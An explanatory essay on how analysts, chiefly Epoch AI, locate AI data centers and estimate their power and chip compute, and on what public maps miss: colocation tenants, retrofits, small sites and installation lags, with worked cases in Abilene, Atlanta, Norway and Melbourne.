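# What open-source maps of AI data centers miss: colocation, retrofits, distributed sites and hidden tenants

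## How analysts find an AI data center and estimate its computing power

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings close together, that houses chips specialized for training and running AI models. No complete public list exists, so researchers map these sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. One of the most detailed public maps comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The group launched it in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) with 13 sites, all in the United States, and by late November 2026 it covered 99, including some abroad. A map like this can miss a site, name the wrong company, or misjudge a site's AI compute, which is the capacity of its specialized AI chips rather than of all the computing equipment there.

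### Who is who at a data center

Analysts can easily name the wrong company because several companies may be involved in the same building. The landlord owns or operates the building and leases space or power to a tenant. The chip owner owns the AI chips inside, and the user is the AI developer or other company whose work runs on them.

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, built to serve OpenAI, divides these roles among several companies. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, built the eight buildings and owns the site with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years, buy about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and rent the computing power to OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarized in Deccan Chronicle's *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips*. Crusoe and Blue Owl are therefore the landlord, Oracle is both tenant and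 chip owner, and OpenAI is the user, so the site could in some sense be called any of these companies' data center.

Epoch AI's database has separate fields for the chip owner and the user, and Epoch AI warns that the chip owner is "not necessarily the owner or operator of the facility". It labels each name confident, likely or speculative. At Abilene, it labels both names confident. *QTS Eagle Mountain*, Epoch AI's entry for a Utah campus where the data center company QTS is the landlord, lists Meta as both chip owner and user, with both labeled speculative.

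### Finding the site

Analysts usually start with written sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news outlets, other databases, social media and Epoch's own older list of GPU clusters (GPUs are the processors that do most AI work). The site in Abilene, Texas, was already on that list. The data firm Aterio had reported Crusoe's Goodnight data center, also in Texas, and the analysts first learned of Amazon's Mississippi sites from a New York Times article.

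Often a lead gives only a city or a county, so analysts have to search the area for the site. For the Mississippi sites, they knew the county, Madison. They scanned satellite images of it, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found that the buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Searches like this sometimes reveal neighboring data centers too. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, the analysts found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

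Analysts distinguish a data center from a warehouse of the same size by the equipment around it: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation close by. The cooling is the most telling sign because AI chips need so much of it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a single cabinet holding 72 of Nvidia's recent chips draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with roughly 10 for a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so liquid carries it away from the chips and large machines outdoors release it into the air.

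The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) judges satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, since the buildings may look too generic to pick out. In practice, analysts therefore depend heavily on someone having already written about the site or a place next door.

Epoch AI prioritizes the largest data centers, with a lower size threshold outside the United States, and leaves out those that opened before 2024, with some exceptions. It adds a planned site only after construction has begun and completion looks likely. The 2024 cutoff keeps the map focused on buildings designed for AI, but it can also exclude an older building with new AI chips, even if analysts know about it.

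### Reading images and documents

Once analysts have a location, they work out what stands there and when each part began running. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, at ten meters per pixel, are detailed enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need commercial images at about 30 centimeters per pixel or finer. Drone video and thermal images can help show whether a building is running.

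Permit documents provide details that the images don't show. Data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air, and the documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Developers often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak, so their total capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak power demand. This estimate is becoming less reliable because more of the largest AI data centers install much less backup capacity than their peak demand. Permit applications can also include blueprints, the address, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name.

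Company statements are the third source, and they need checking. In April 2025 Khazna, a Gulf data center company, announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with an image from less than three weeks earlier, in which parts of the building had no foundation yet. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The company first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of an "initial project phase" to December 2026.

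The timeline in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* combines company statements, satellite images and a state filing. On September 30, 2025, Crusoe (2025) announced that the two-building first phase of the campus was running. A satellite image from four days earlier showed neatly parked cars at Building 1 but trucks and construction equipment still at Building 2, so the analysts counted only Building 1. They added Building 2 in December, on the completion date in a Texas state filing, which agreed with later images. In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above. But a month later Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts (MW) were operational, enough for only two buildings, so the analysts waited until May to count the next two. In September, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. That is 103 MW per building, the same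 figure Crusoe had given earlier.

### From cooling equipment to IT power

The companies have disclosed an unusual amount about Abilene. For most sites, analysts have to estimate IT power from the cooling equipment. IT power is the power capacity available to servers, networking and storage, excluding cooling and other building loads. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a server becomes heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the servers can draw.

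Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from features visible in an image, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. The formula is then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Capacity per cooling unit is the heat one unit can remove, in megawatts, and analysts count the units in the image. They divide the total capacity by the cooling overhead, a figure somewhat above 1, because the equipment removes heat from power supplies and lighting as well as servers. For example, 60 units that can each remove 2 MW provide 120 MW of cooling, and dividing by an overhead of 1.2 gives 100 MW of IT power.

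The estimate depends as much on the type of cooling equipment as on the number of units. A cooling tower evaporates water and has a few very large fans, while an air-cooled chiller blows air across refrigerant coils and has many small ones. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the analysts first got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size, because they had applied the cooling-tower model to machines that turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

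IT power is easy to confuse with total facility power, which also includes cooling and other loads. Companies quote both, often without saying which. Epoch AI estimates total power by multiplying IT power by a factor called peak power usage effectiveness, which by default is 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. The developer Vantage, for example, reports 1.4 GW for its Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) notes that this is IT power and puts the total at about 2 GW. The 1.2 GW often quoted for Abilene is total power, and the site's IT power is 824 MW.

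### From IT power to chips

A second formula turns the power into a number of chips:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rated power of one AI chip, from the manufacturer's specifications. Server overhead is an AI server's total power divided by the power of its AI chips, and it accounts for the server's ordinary processors, memory and networking. IT overhead is the site's total IT power divided by the power of its AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for all chips. For servers without Nvidia chips, the analysts use 1.74 for the two overheads combined, based on Nvidia's GB200 system.

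Each building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power and about 50,000 chips, or roughly 2.1 kilowatts per chip. Dividing that by 1.74 gives about 1.2 kilowatts for the chip itself; the rest powers the equipment around it.

Where a company discloses its chip count, analysts reverse the usual calculation and estimate IT power from the chips. They trust this estimate more than one based on cooling, but they can seldom make it. Disclosures also need careful reading. Crusoe (2025) wrote that each Abilene building would operate up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a cabinet of 72 chips, so taken literally this means up to 3.6 million chips per building. In Epoch AI's experience, such phrases usually refer to individual chips, which here would mean up to 50,000 per building.

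The formula requires a chip type, which usually nobody has disclosed. In that case, the analysts look at which chips the owner was buying at the time and assume that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, they assume a mix of two recent generations of Google's TPU chips. For a Microsoft building running by the second quarter of 2025, they assume Nvidia's B200.

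To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the AI compute of one Nvidia H100 chip, compared by peak 8-bit operations per second:

H100e = total peak 8-bit operations per second / 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The divisor is the H100's own peak speed without "sparsity", a shortcut for data with many zeros that most AI work does not use. Nvidia's data sheet gives a figure twice as high because it assumes sparsity. Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because, as far as its analysts know, most of the largest training runs use them. Each Abilene building has a capacity of about 127,000 H100e, so each of its chips equals about two and a half H100s. The unit measures what the chips could do at full speed, not how busy they are.

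Estimates of computing power depend heavily on the assumed chip type. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and *Google Papillion* describe two Nebraska campuses, each with three running buildings and 237 MW of IT power, but estimate 199,000 H100e for Omaha and 101,000 for Papillion. Almost all of the difference comes from opening dates. The analysts estimate that Omaha's third building opened around June 2026, and they assigned it newer chips. It adds 111,000 H100e on 79 MW, while the first building, open since April 2024, adds only 40,000 on the same power. They project about 400,000 H100e for a fifth building, which they expect in 2028.

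When analysts don't know who owns the chips, they base their estimate of computing power on the chips generally available when each building opened. Epoch AI's *QTS Richmond 2*, an entry for a Virginia campus with no named chip owner, converts 180 MW of IT power to 183,000 H100e this way. An analyst who attributes a building to the wrong owner may also assign it the wrong chips and so get the compute wrong.

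### What the method takes for granted

This procedure suits a large new campus with one occupant. It relies on assumptions that don't hold for other kinds of site. If the first assumption below fails, the map omits the site. If any of the others fails, the map may include the site but give a wrong number or name.

- The site leaves a public trace. Many data centers under 100 MW attract no news coverage, and some local governments put no permits online.
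- Its cooling is visible from above. Amazon's standard cloud buildings have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that smaller data centers inside existing commercial or industrial buildings may show none of the usual signs.
- One occupant uses the whole building. Colocation breaks this, because a company that rents space for its own servers in someone else's data center often shares the cooling with other tenants. In Epoch AI's *xAI QTS Atlanta* the analysts did not attribute the building's cooling to xAI, which occupies only part of it, and relied on a chip count from documents the company had filed with a county development authority.
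- The chips match what the owner was buying when the building opened. A retrofit breaks this: an operator who puts new chips into an old data center may change nothing on the outside, and the opening date then points to the wrong generation.
- Nearby buildings form one site. Epoch AI groups buildings that share a chip owner or a facility operator and stand, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. A developer that spreads one pool of compute over distant locations will appear as several sites. The opposite mistake is possible as well, since Microsoft has taken the land next to OpenAI's Abilene campus with Crusoe as its partner too, and a shared operator is enough to put two unrelated users under one entry.

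## How much AI compute the public maps miss

Epoch AI estimates that its map covered 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The map could therefore be missing between 21% and 70% of that compute.

Coverage is a simple fraction:

Coverage = AI compute running at mapped sites / AI compute running worldwide

Analysts estimate the numerator from the bottom up, by adding up individual sites. Nobody has a complete list of sites, so they estimate the denominator from the top down, using chip sales, which doesn't require knowing where the chips are. The sales figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that tracks the largest designers of AI chips, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The full coverage calculation is in a code notebook linked from Epoch AI's methodology.

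Coverage includes only running chips, so a planned site adds nothing until it opens. Epoch AI's June 2026 dataset has 56 sites, but only about 30 had any chips running at the end of March.

### Chips sold but not yet running

A chip can't be used until it is installed in a data center and switched on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. If chips take one quarter to go into service, only those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e, were running at the end of the year. If they take two quarters, only about 12 million were running.

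The delay matters this much because the stock of chips grows so fast. It roughly tripled in 2025, or grew about 32% per quarter. Each extra quarter of delay therefore lowers the estimate of what is running by about 25%.

The evidence on the real delay is thin. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took only weeks. That suggests one quarter could be too long. But Epoch AI points out that Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a company that assembles servers, before any cloud company has received them, which would make the delay longer.

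The choice of delay makes a large difference to coverage. For March 31, 2026, Epoch AI counted 5.2 million H100e running at mapped sites, against 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, so coverage is 26% with a three-month delay. With a six-month delay, the world total would be about 16 million and coverage about 33%. The unmapped amount would fall from 15 million H100e to about 11 million, even with no new sites mapped.

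The delay also affects the numerator, since analysts use it to guess which chips a building contains. If the real delay is longer than they assume, fewer chips are running worldwide than they think, so true coverage is higher than they estimate. But the mapped buildings also contain older, slower chips than they think, which lowers true coverage and partly cancels the first error.

### From coverage to missing compute

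Coverage can be turned into an amount of missing compute:

Unmapped compute = mapped compute × (1/coverage − 1)

At 46% coverage, the unmapped amount is about 1.2 times the mapped amount. The ratio is 2.3 at 30% coverage and 0.27 at 79%, so it varies by a factor of almost nine across the coverage interval, even though coverage itself varies by less than three. "About half is missing" is a reasonable best guess, but using the missing amount in a further calculation as if it were known is much less safe.

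### Sites not yet researched

Part of the gap exists because researchers haven't got to some sites yet. The map's history suggests this part used to be large. The September figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the other figures come from its launch announcement, June dataset and methodology.

| Date | Sites on the map | Coverage | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 13 | about 15% | 2.5 million of about 15 million H100e delivered |
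| March 31, 2026 | 56 (dataset of June) | 26% | 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100e, three-month delay |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% | chip sales |
| December 3, 2026 | 99 | 46% | chip sales, 90% interval 30% to 79% |

The November 2025 figure isn't quite comparable with the later ones because its total included all the compute "delivered by chip manufacturers globally", without allowing for the time needed to install the chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted that wording from the website at the time. With a one-quarter delay for installation, the total would have been between 12 and 16 million H100e, and the same 13 sites would have covered 16% to 21% of it. The real rise is still large, but a bit smaller than the table shows.

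Coverage seems to have risen because analysts added sites rather than because the sites they already knew about grew, based on a rough check using the June dataset, which lists each site's compute over time. Epoch AI's launch announcement names seven of the original 13 sites, and those seven had about 2.1 million H100e running at the end of March 2026. Even if the other six were the largest US sites remaining in the dataset, the original 13 would have had about 3.3 million H100e, or 16% of the world total. Without new sites, coverage would have stayed roughly where it started, because the known sites and the world total were both growing quickly.

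Some of the added sites were already running before November 2025, when the map covered only the United States. According to Epoch AI's dataset, Alibaba's Zhangbei data center in China and Oracle's data center in Batam, Indonesia, both had AI chips in operation before then.

A similar check for the following months relies on projections. In June, Epoch AI expected the compute at its 56 sites to roughly double between the end of March and mid-September. If the world's stock was still tripling every year, it would have grown by about two thirds over the same period, and coverage would have risen from 26% to about 31%. The reported figure was 44%, so most of the increase probably came from the 30 or so sites added by then and from revised estimates for existing ones.

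Since September, coverage has risen much more slowly, by two percentage points with 13 more sites. This is partly because the world's stock is also growing. At the same growth rate, it grows by about a quarter in eleven weeks, so mapped compute has to grow by a quarter just to keep coverage at 44%. Another reason is that the newest additions tend to be small. Epoch AI listed 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power in one autumn snapshot and 99 sites with 15.7 GW in a later one. Most of that increase came from two sites already on the map, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio.

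So most of the rise in coverage since 2025 came from more effort, and further effort would raise it again, especially outside the United States. But each added percentage point would take many more sites than before. The first 13 sites gave about 15% coverage, and the next 86 added about 31 percentage points.

### Sites the rules leave out

Epoch AI also deliberately leaves smaller sites off its map. To be included, a US site needs roughly 100 MW of IT power at its full planned size, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

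That threshold can exclude a lot of compute. A single 103 MW building at Abilene holds about 127,000 H100e. Colossus 1, the largest AI data center in the world in September 2024, had about 100,000 at the time. A new US site just under the threshold could hold as much compute as Colossus 1 did then and still be excluded.

The effect of the 2024 cutoff is harder to assess. Epoch AI notes that chips sold in the last two years make up a large majority of the world's stock, so the cutoff would exclude little if old buildings held only old chips. But sales data don't include the age of the building each chip went into, so they can't be used to count the new chips in old buildings.

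Other researchers have set the threshold much lower. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, compiled 403 data centers that operated in the contiguous United States between May 2024 and April 2025. They used three criteria:

- The operator is a hyperscaler or a colocation company that serves hyperscalers at scale.
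- The site's electrical capacity is in the tens of megawatts.
- Satellite images and footprint data show the large, modular buildings typical of such companies.

The dataset of 403 sites has no minimum floor area for inclusion, because newer AI facilities can fit far more power into the same space, and it excludes cryptocurrency mines. The median site has a capacity of 36 MW, including cooling. Together, the sites have about 16 GW of total facility power, compared with 20.4 GW for the 99 sites on Epoch AI's map.

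Guidi and colleagues estimate that their sites account for 56% to 82% of the electricity used by US hyperscale data centers. This range isn't comparable to the 46% figure, because it counts an old data center full of ordinary servers as much as an AI data center that draws the same power, and it excludes sites abroad. A data center run by an AI developer, like Colossus 2, may not meet the first criterion. The range comes from assuming that the sites use 48% to 70% of their capacity on average, and has little to do with how many sites are missing. The national total used for comparison, roughly 120 terawatt-hours, is itself derived from International Energy Agency estimates.

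I would still take one thing from their work about the gap in AI maps.

Sites well below Epoch AI's US threshold aren't necessarily hard to find, since the team located hundreds of them with commercial data and satellite images. But this kind of evidence doesn't establish whether the buildings contain AI chips.

A lower threshold doesn't guarantee better coverage either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Epoch AI's older dataset of GPU clusters, which included any system with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one. With Colossus 2 as the leading system today, that rule would include a site with about 15,000 H100e. The dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, even though it now lists over 500 clusters. It relied mainly on company disclosures and media reports, so it included a small system only if somebody had publicized it.

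### Errors in the estimates

Some of the gap may not correspond to any chips. If the estimate of the world's total compute is too high, the maps will seem to miss more than they do.

Most of the sales estimates for individual chips have 90% intervals that span a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia's chips and least confident about Amazon's Trainium. For Amazon, the numerator and denominator of the fraction aren't fully independent, because the sales estimate draws partly on large Trainium data centers that analysts have found.

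Nvidia's disclosures allow a rare check on Epoch AI's sales model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals are close, but a Blackwell chip counts for about two and a half H100s, so the model is about 7% too low in H100 equivalents. This makes the maps' coverage look slightly too high.

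Epoch AI's total leaves out chips from smaller designers, which lowers it, and still counts retired chips, which raises it. Epoch AI expects both effects to be small.

Compute estimates for mapped sites can also be wrong. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the map, records large revisions to individual sites. On November 1, 2026, the estimate for Huawei's data center in Wuhu, China, rose from 76,000 to 97,000 H100e as construction progressed. Five days later, the analysts cut it to 53,000 because they now thought the site held a different mix of chips, though their power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. On October 28, they had raised the estimate for Abilene from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e, which they classed as a revision rather than new construction.

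Mistakes like these should partly average out over 99 sites, but a mistake in an assumption that applies to every site, such as how much power a server uses beyond its chips, would not.

### Sites that leave little trace

Epoch AI thinks that the many small data centers under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI compute.

Nobody can directly measure the compute at unknown sites. An analyst would have to start with the world total, then subtract the mapped sites, the sites excluded by the maps' rules, the known sites still waiting for research and the chips that aren't running yet. Each of those numbers is uncertain, and the errors all end up in the remainder. In the March 2026 figures, changing the assumed delay before chips start running by three months moved the estimate of unmapped compute by about 4 million H100 equivalents, which is more than the original 13 sites held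 at the time.

Small and older data centers could plausibly account for all the missing compute if coverage is at the top of its interval. At the bottom, the missing compute is more than twice the mapped amount, which leaves room for many untraceable sites. We can't tell from the coverage estimate alone which is the case, so the missing 54% can't be assumed to be hidden compute.

A hidden site larger than any on the map is less likely. Epoch AI searched for the largest data centers first and doubts that many bigger ones remain undiscovered, although it may have missed a large facility outside the United States. The missing chips don't necessarily belong to the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's operating AI compute. Much of the rest went to recommending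 posts and ads, running freely available models, serving cloud customers and similar work, which companies can do in data centers too small or ordinary to attract much attention.

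## AI chips in shared colocation buildings

Many of these ordinary-looking buildings are colocation data centers, where companies rent space for their own servers. Analysts may know where such a building is and how much power it can deliver, but not how many AI chips are inside or who owns them.

### From a few cabinets to a whole campus

Tenants can rent very different amounts of space. Data Center Map's *QTS Atlanta 1 DC2*, a directory entry for a building run by the landlord QTS, lists partial cabinets, full cabinets, cages, suites and build-to-suit space. A cage is a fenced-off part of a room, and a suite is a separate room (landlords often call a large one a hall). Build-to-suit means the landlord designs the space, or a whole building, for one tenant.

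A small leased space can hold a lot of AI compute. Ten cabinets, each with 72 recent Nvidia chips, would fit in a cage, draw a little over 1 MW and provide about 1,800 H100e. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* (2026) describes much larger leases, some covering entire campuses. Most of the examples below come from that survey of neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

| What the tenant rents | Example | What images can measure |
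| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of a room | Ten cabinets in a cage, about 1 MW | Nothing specific to the tenant |
| One or more halls | Nebius, about 5 MW in a Kansas City colocation building (2024) | The total for all tenants |
| A whole building | Lambda, a 23 MW building under construction in Chicago | The tenant's capacity, if there is only one tenant |
| A whole campus | Nscale, 323 MW under contract in Ward County, Texas | The tenant's capacity, if there is only one tenant |

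A building with one tenant can look the same from above as a building with many. QTS (2013) reported over 200 customers in its main Atlanta facility. Analysts therefore need a document, or at least a good argument, showing that a company is the building's only tenant before they can use the cooling equipment to estimate that company's compute.

### Why the cooling can't be divided

A landlord usually builds one cooling system for many tenants. In an older QTS building in Atlanta, the equipment includes chillers, cooling towers and storage for 90,000 gallons of chilled water, according to QTS (2024). In a system like this, pipes carry chilled water to the rooms and bring the heat back to the same machines outside. Counting the fans on those machines gives an estimate for the building, and the tenant's part of it is:

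Tenant's IT power = building's IT power × tenant's share of that power

Nothing on the roof shows what share of a building's power an AI tenant uses. The tenant's share of floor space is a poor estimate, because AI cabinets draw so much more power than ordinary ones. If an AI tenant has a tenth of the cabinets in a building, and each draws 100 kilowatts while every other cabinet draws 10, that tenant uses 53% of the power.

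Backup generators have the same problem, and landlords may also install more of them than the servers need. QTS offers tenants "N+1" power, with one spare unit beyond what the load requires, or "2N", with two complete sets of equipment. If a landlord duplicates the generators as well, their total capacity could be twice the building's peak demand.

Permits seldom help divide the total. The landlord normally owns the generators and applies for the air-quality permit, so the landlord's name is on it. When a tenant later fills a hall with AI servers, the generators may stay the same, in which case nobody needs to change the permit.

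Analysts can assume that most finished space has a tenant. Telecom Ramblings' *Why colos are moving up the stack into bare metal and GPUaaS* (2026), by the founder of a company that arranges financing for AI chips, puts vacancy in North American data centers at 1.4% at the end of 2025. But a tenant may lease power long before installing servers, and a low vacancy rate doesn't show which tenants have AI chips.

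### xAI's cluster in Atlanta

The QTS building in the directory entry, at 1025 Jefferson Street in Atlanta, holds chips that belong to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI. It is a useful test because the building's capacity and the tenant's chip count are public.

The chip count became public because Musk's social network X, formerly Twitter, applied to Fulton County's development authority in late 2023 for a lower property tax on $700 million of AI equipment. The fact sheet in Develop Fulton's *Preliminary Agenda* (2023) gives the building's address, lists X as the project's owner and mentions work on a "data center room", but does not give a chip count. The board approved the request in January 2024, after X's representatives confirmed that it covered only equipment, according to Develop Fulton's *Minutes* (2024).

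xAI joined the deal later. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk's xAI is buying equipment—and getting a tax break*, reported on the final agreement, which Fortune had obtained through a public records request. It showed that X and xAI had both bought equipment. Business Insider then reported the number of chips from documents filed with the authority: 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 A100s, an older Nvidia model. Epoch AI uses that count and estimates that the cluster started running around February 2025.

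The count converts to IT power like this:

- H100: 11,000 × 1,275 W × 1.14 = 15.99 MW
- A100: 1,448 × 812.5 W × 1.14 = 1.34 MW
- Total: 17.33 MW

The figures in watts are each chip's share of its server's power, and 1.14 is Epoch AI's usual IT overhead.

QTS (2024) lists 72 MW of critical power for the whole building. Critical power is the backed-up power available to tenants' equipment, so it is roughly the same as IT power. xAI's chips need about 24% of the 72 MW, so an analyst who attributed the whole building to xAI would overestimate xAI's IT power there by a factor of 4.2.

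The error in estimated AI compute could be larger. If the analyst assumed that H100s used all 72 MW, the estimate would be about 49,500 H100s, compared with the roughly 11,500 H100e that xAI disclosed. If the analyst assumed newer B200 chips instead, the estimate would be about 87,000 H100e, more than seven times the disclosed figure.

The error would be even larger if the analyst attributed the whole campus to xAI. QTS has several buildings there with at least 278 MW between them, 16 times what xAI's chips need. This mistake is plausible because Epoch AI can group nearby buildings that share an operator, and QTS operates all of these.

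It's slightly uncertain which building the chips are in. X moved into QTS space in Atlanta around 2014, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk's Twitter/X denied tax break for AI hardware in Georgia*, but the directory dates the 1025 building to 2020. X's original servers must have been somewhere else, perhaps in the older building next door at 1033. The same lesson would apply there, because that building has at least 70 MW of critical power and xAI's share would be at most 25%.

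Epoch AI avoids the large overestimate by counting only the disclosed chips, which leaves out the other 55 MW or so. QTS advertises a direct link to Amazon's cloud and more than 20 network partners at the building, which suggests it has many ordinary business customers. Some of those customers could also have AI chips, and a map that counts only xAI's would miss them.

The estimate for xAI could also be out of date. Epoch AI found no significant change to the building in images from August 2025 and July 2026, but this is weak evidence about the chips, because cabinets can be added to an existing hall without changing the outside. Kwanza Hall, the authority's chairman, told Mathews that the companies might want to invest more over time, either there or at other sites. The estimate is too low if they have added chips, and too high if they have moved some of the old ones elsewhere.

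### Counting the whole building or only the disclosed chips

Analysts rarely have both numbers, so they have to choose between risking an overcount and risking an undercount. In Norway, Epoch AI credits a whole building to one tenant. In Melbourne, it counts only the chips the tenant has disclosed.

The Norwegian building belongs to Bulk Infrastructure, a Nordic data center company, and the tenant is the neocloud CoreWeave. In *CoreWeave partners with Bulk* (2025), Bulk Infrastructure promised one of Europe's largest Nvidia deployments by that summer but didn't give the size of the lease. Data Center Dynamics reported in *CoreWeave to deploy Nvidia GB200 NVL72 cluster at Bulk Infrastructure data center* that the companies hadn't shared the size of the cluster either.

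Bulk had started work on a 42 MW building by January 2024, and the building looked finished in satellite images by late July 2025. Because the dates fit well, Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* (2026) assumes that CoreWeave leases all 42 MW, which gives 51,000 H100e.

The reported price makes 42 MW plausible, as a rough check. Nordic Property News' *One of Europe's largest data centers will be built in Norway* cites a Norwegian newspaper's figure of 13 billion kroner, or about $1.2 billion, for the investment. Epoch AI assumes that a data center costs $38 million per megawatt of IT power, including $26 million for servers and networking. At those rates, $1.2 billion would buy about 32 MW if it covers everything, or about 46 MW if it covers only CoreWeave's servers and networking. Nobody has said what the newspaper's figure includes.

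If CoreWeave leases only half the building, the estimate for CoreWeave is twice the true figure. The map's total would also be too high if the other tenants don't run AI chips. If they do, the total might be about right, and the only error would be attributing all the chips to CoreWeave. The estimate for CoreWeave could also be too low, because it may have space in another building on the campus, for which Bulk has secured 400 MW.

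In Melbourne, the tenant is Firmus, an Australian AI infrastructure company working with the data center company CDC. Firmus (2026) announced a contract to install about 18,400 of Nvidia's GB300 chips there for an unnamed technology company. Epoch AI's *Southgate Melbourne* (2026) puts the installation at 41 MW and the equivalent of 46,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Epoch AI's analysts counted 30 chillers on the roof in October 2025 and 53 in May 2026, which they judged "more than enough" for the 18,400 chips. They counted only those chips because nobody had confirmed any others. The spare cooling capacity might be for future chips, other tenants or backup.

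Press reports disagree about the site's power. W.Media's *Firmus partners CDC on Southgate to scale to 1.6 GW* gives 150 MW for Melbourne, with 18,500 chips. Energy Connects' *Nvidia Partners in $2.9 Billion Australia Data Center Drive* (2025), a Bloomberg story, gives 150 MW as the combined total for Melbourne and a second site in Tasmania. Bloomberg's figure seems more likely, since 18,500 chips would need only about 41 MW. An analyst who treated all 150 MW as IT power in Melbourne and assumed the same type of chip would estimate about 170,000 H100e.

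If the Melbourne estimate is wrong, it is probably too low, because it counts only disclosed chips. Firmus described the contract as its second with a large customer for the wider project, and some of the first customer's chips may also be in Melbourne. Other companies' AI chips may be nearby as well. Monash University's *About MAVERIC compute platform* describes an Nvidia supercomputer at CDC's Melbourne campus but doesn't name the building. The estimate could be too high for now if installation is late. Epoch AI's opening date of August 9, 2026 is a projection from the May image, in which construction didn't look quite complete.

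The Norwegian figure is close to the most that CoreWeave could have in that building, while the Melbourne figure is closer to the least that Firmus plans to have. Both go into the same world total, where the errors may partly cancel, but only by luck. The errors remain in estimates of a particular company's compute.

### How much AI compute is in leased buildings

CoreWeave, the largest company that specializes in renting out AI chips, has grown mostly in other companies' buildings. The figures below come from its testimony to the US Senate, its *2025 Annual Report* and, for March 2026, Measured AI.

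| Date | Data centers | Active power | Average per data center |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2023 | 10 | over 70 MW | 7 MW |
| End of 2024 | 32 | about 360 MW | 11 MW |
| End of 2025 | 43 | over 850 MW | 20 MW |
| March 31, 2026 | 49 | over 1,000 MW | 20 MW |

Measured AI describes essentially all 49 as leased. CoreWeave does own a facility in Kenilworth, New Jersey, which it bought for $322 million, and it expects to open its first self-built data center later in 2026. By the middle of the year, it had 1.5 GW of active power and about 3.7 GW under contract, according to its *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026).

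CoreWeave's sites average 20 MW, so most are under 100 MW, and Epoch AI's map is more likely to miss data centers of that size. The map does include some small US sites, such as xAI's in Atlanta. One CoreWeave site in Denton, Texas, had about 130 MW and more than 50,000 chips in March 2026, and without it the average falls to about 18 MW. Some of the small leases may be inside large campuses that are already on the map, perhaps under another company's name.

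CoreWeave's figures also allow a rough estimate of its AI compute. At the end of 2024 it had 250,000 chips and 360 MW of active power, or 1.44 kilowatts per chip. The formula used for Atlanta gives almost exactly the same figure for an H100, so active power seems to be close to IT power. The 850 MW at the end of 2025 would then support about 600,000 H100e if the chips were all H100s, or about 1 million if they were all B200s.

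That is roughly 4% to 6% of the 16 million H100e running worldwide at the time, assuming one quarter between sale and installation. The map already includes some of this compute, at sites like the one in Norway, so small CoreWeave leases can explain only a modest part of what is unmapped. Other neoclouds add to that part, but some are much smaller. Lambda built its network almost entirely from colocation space, and Measured AI puts that network at under 100 MW.

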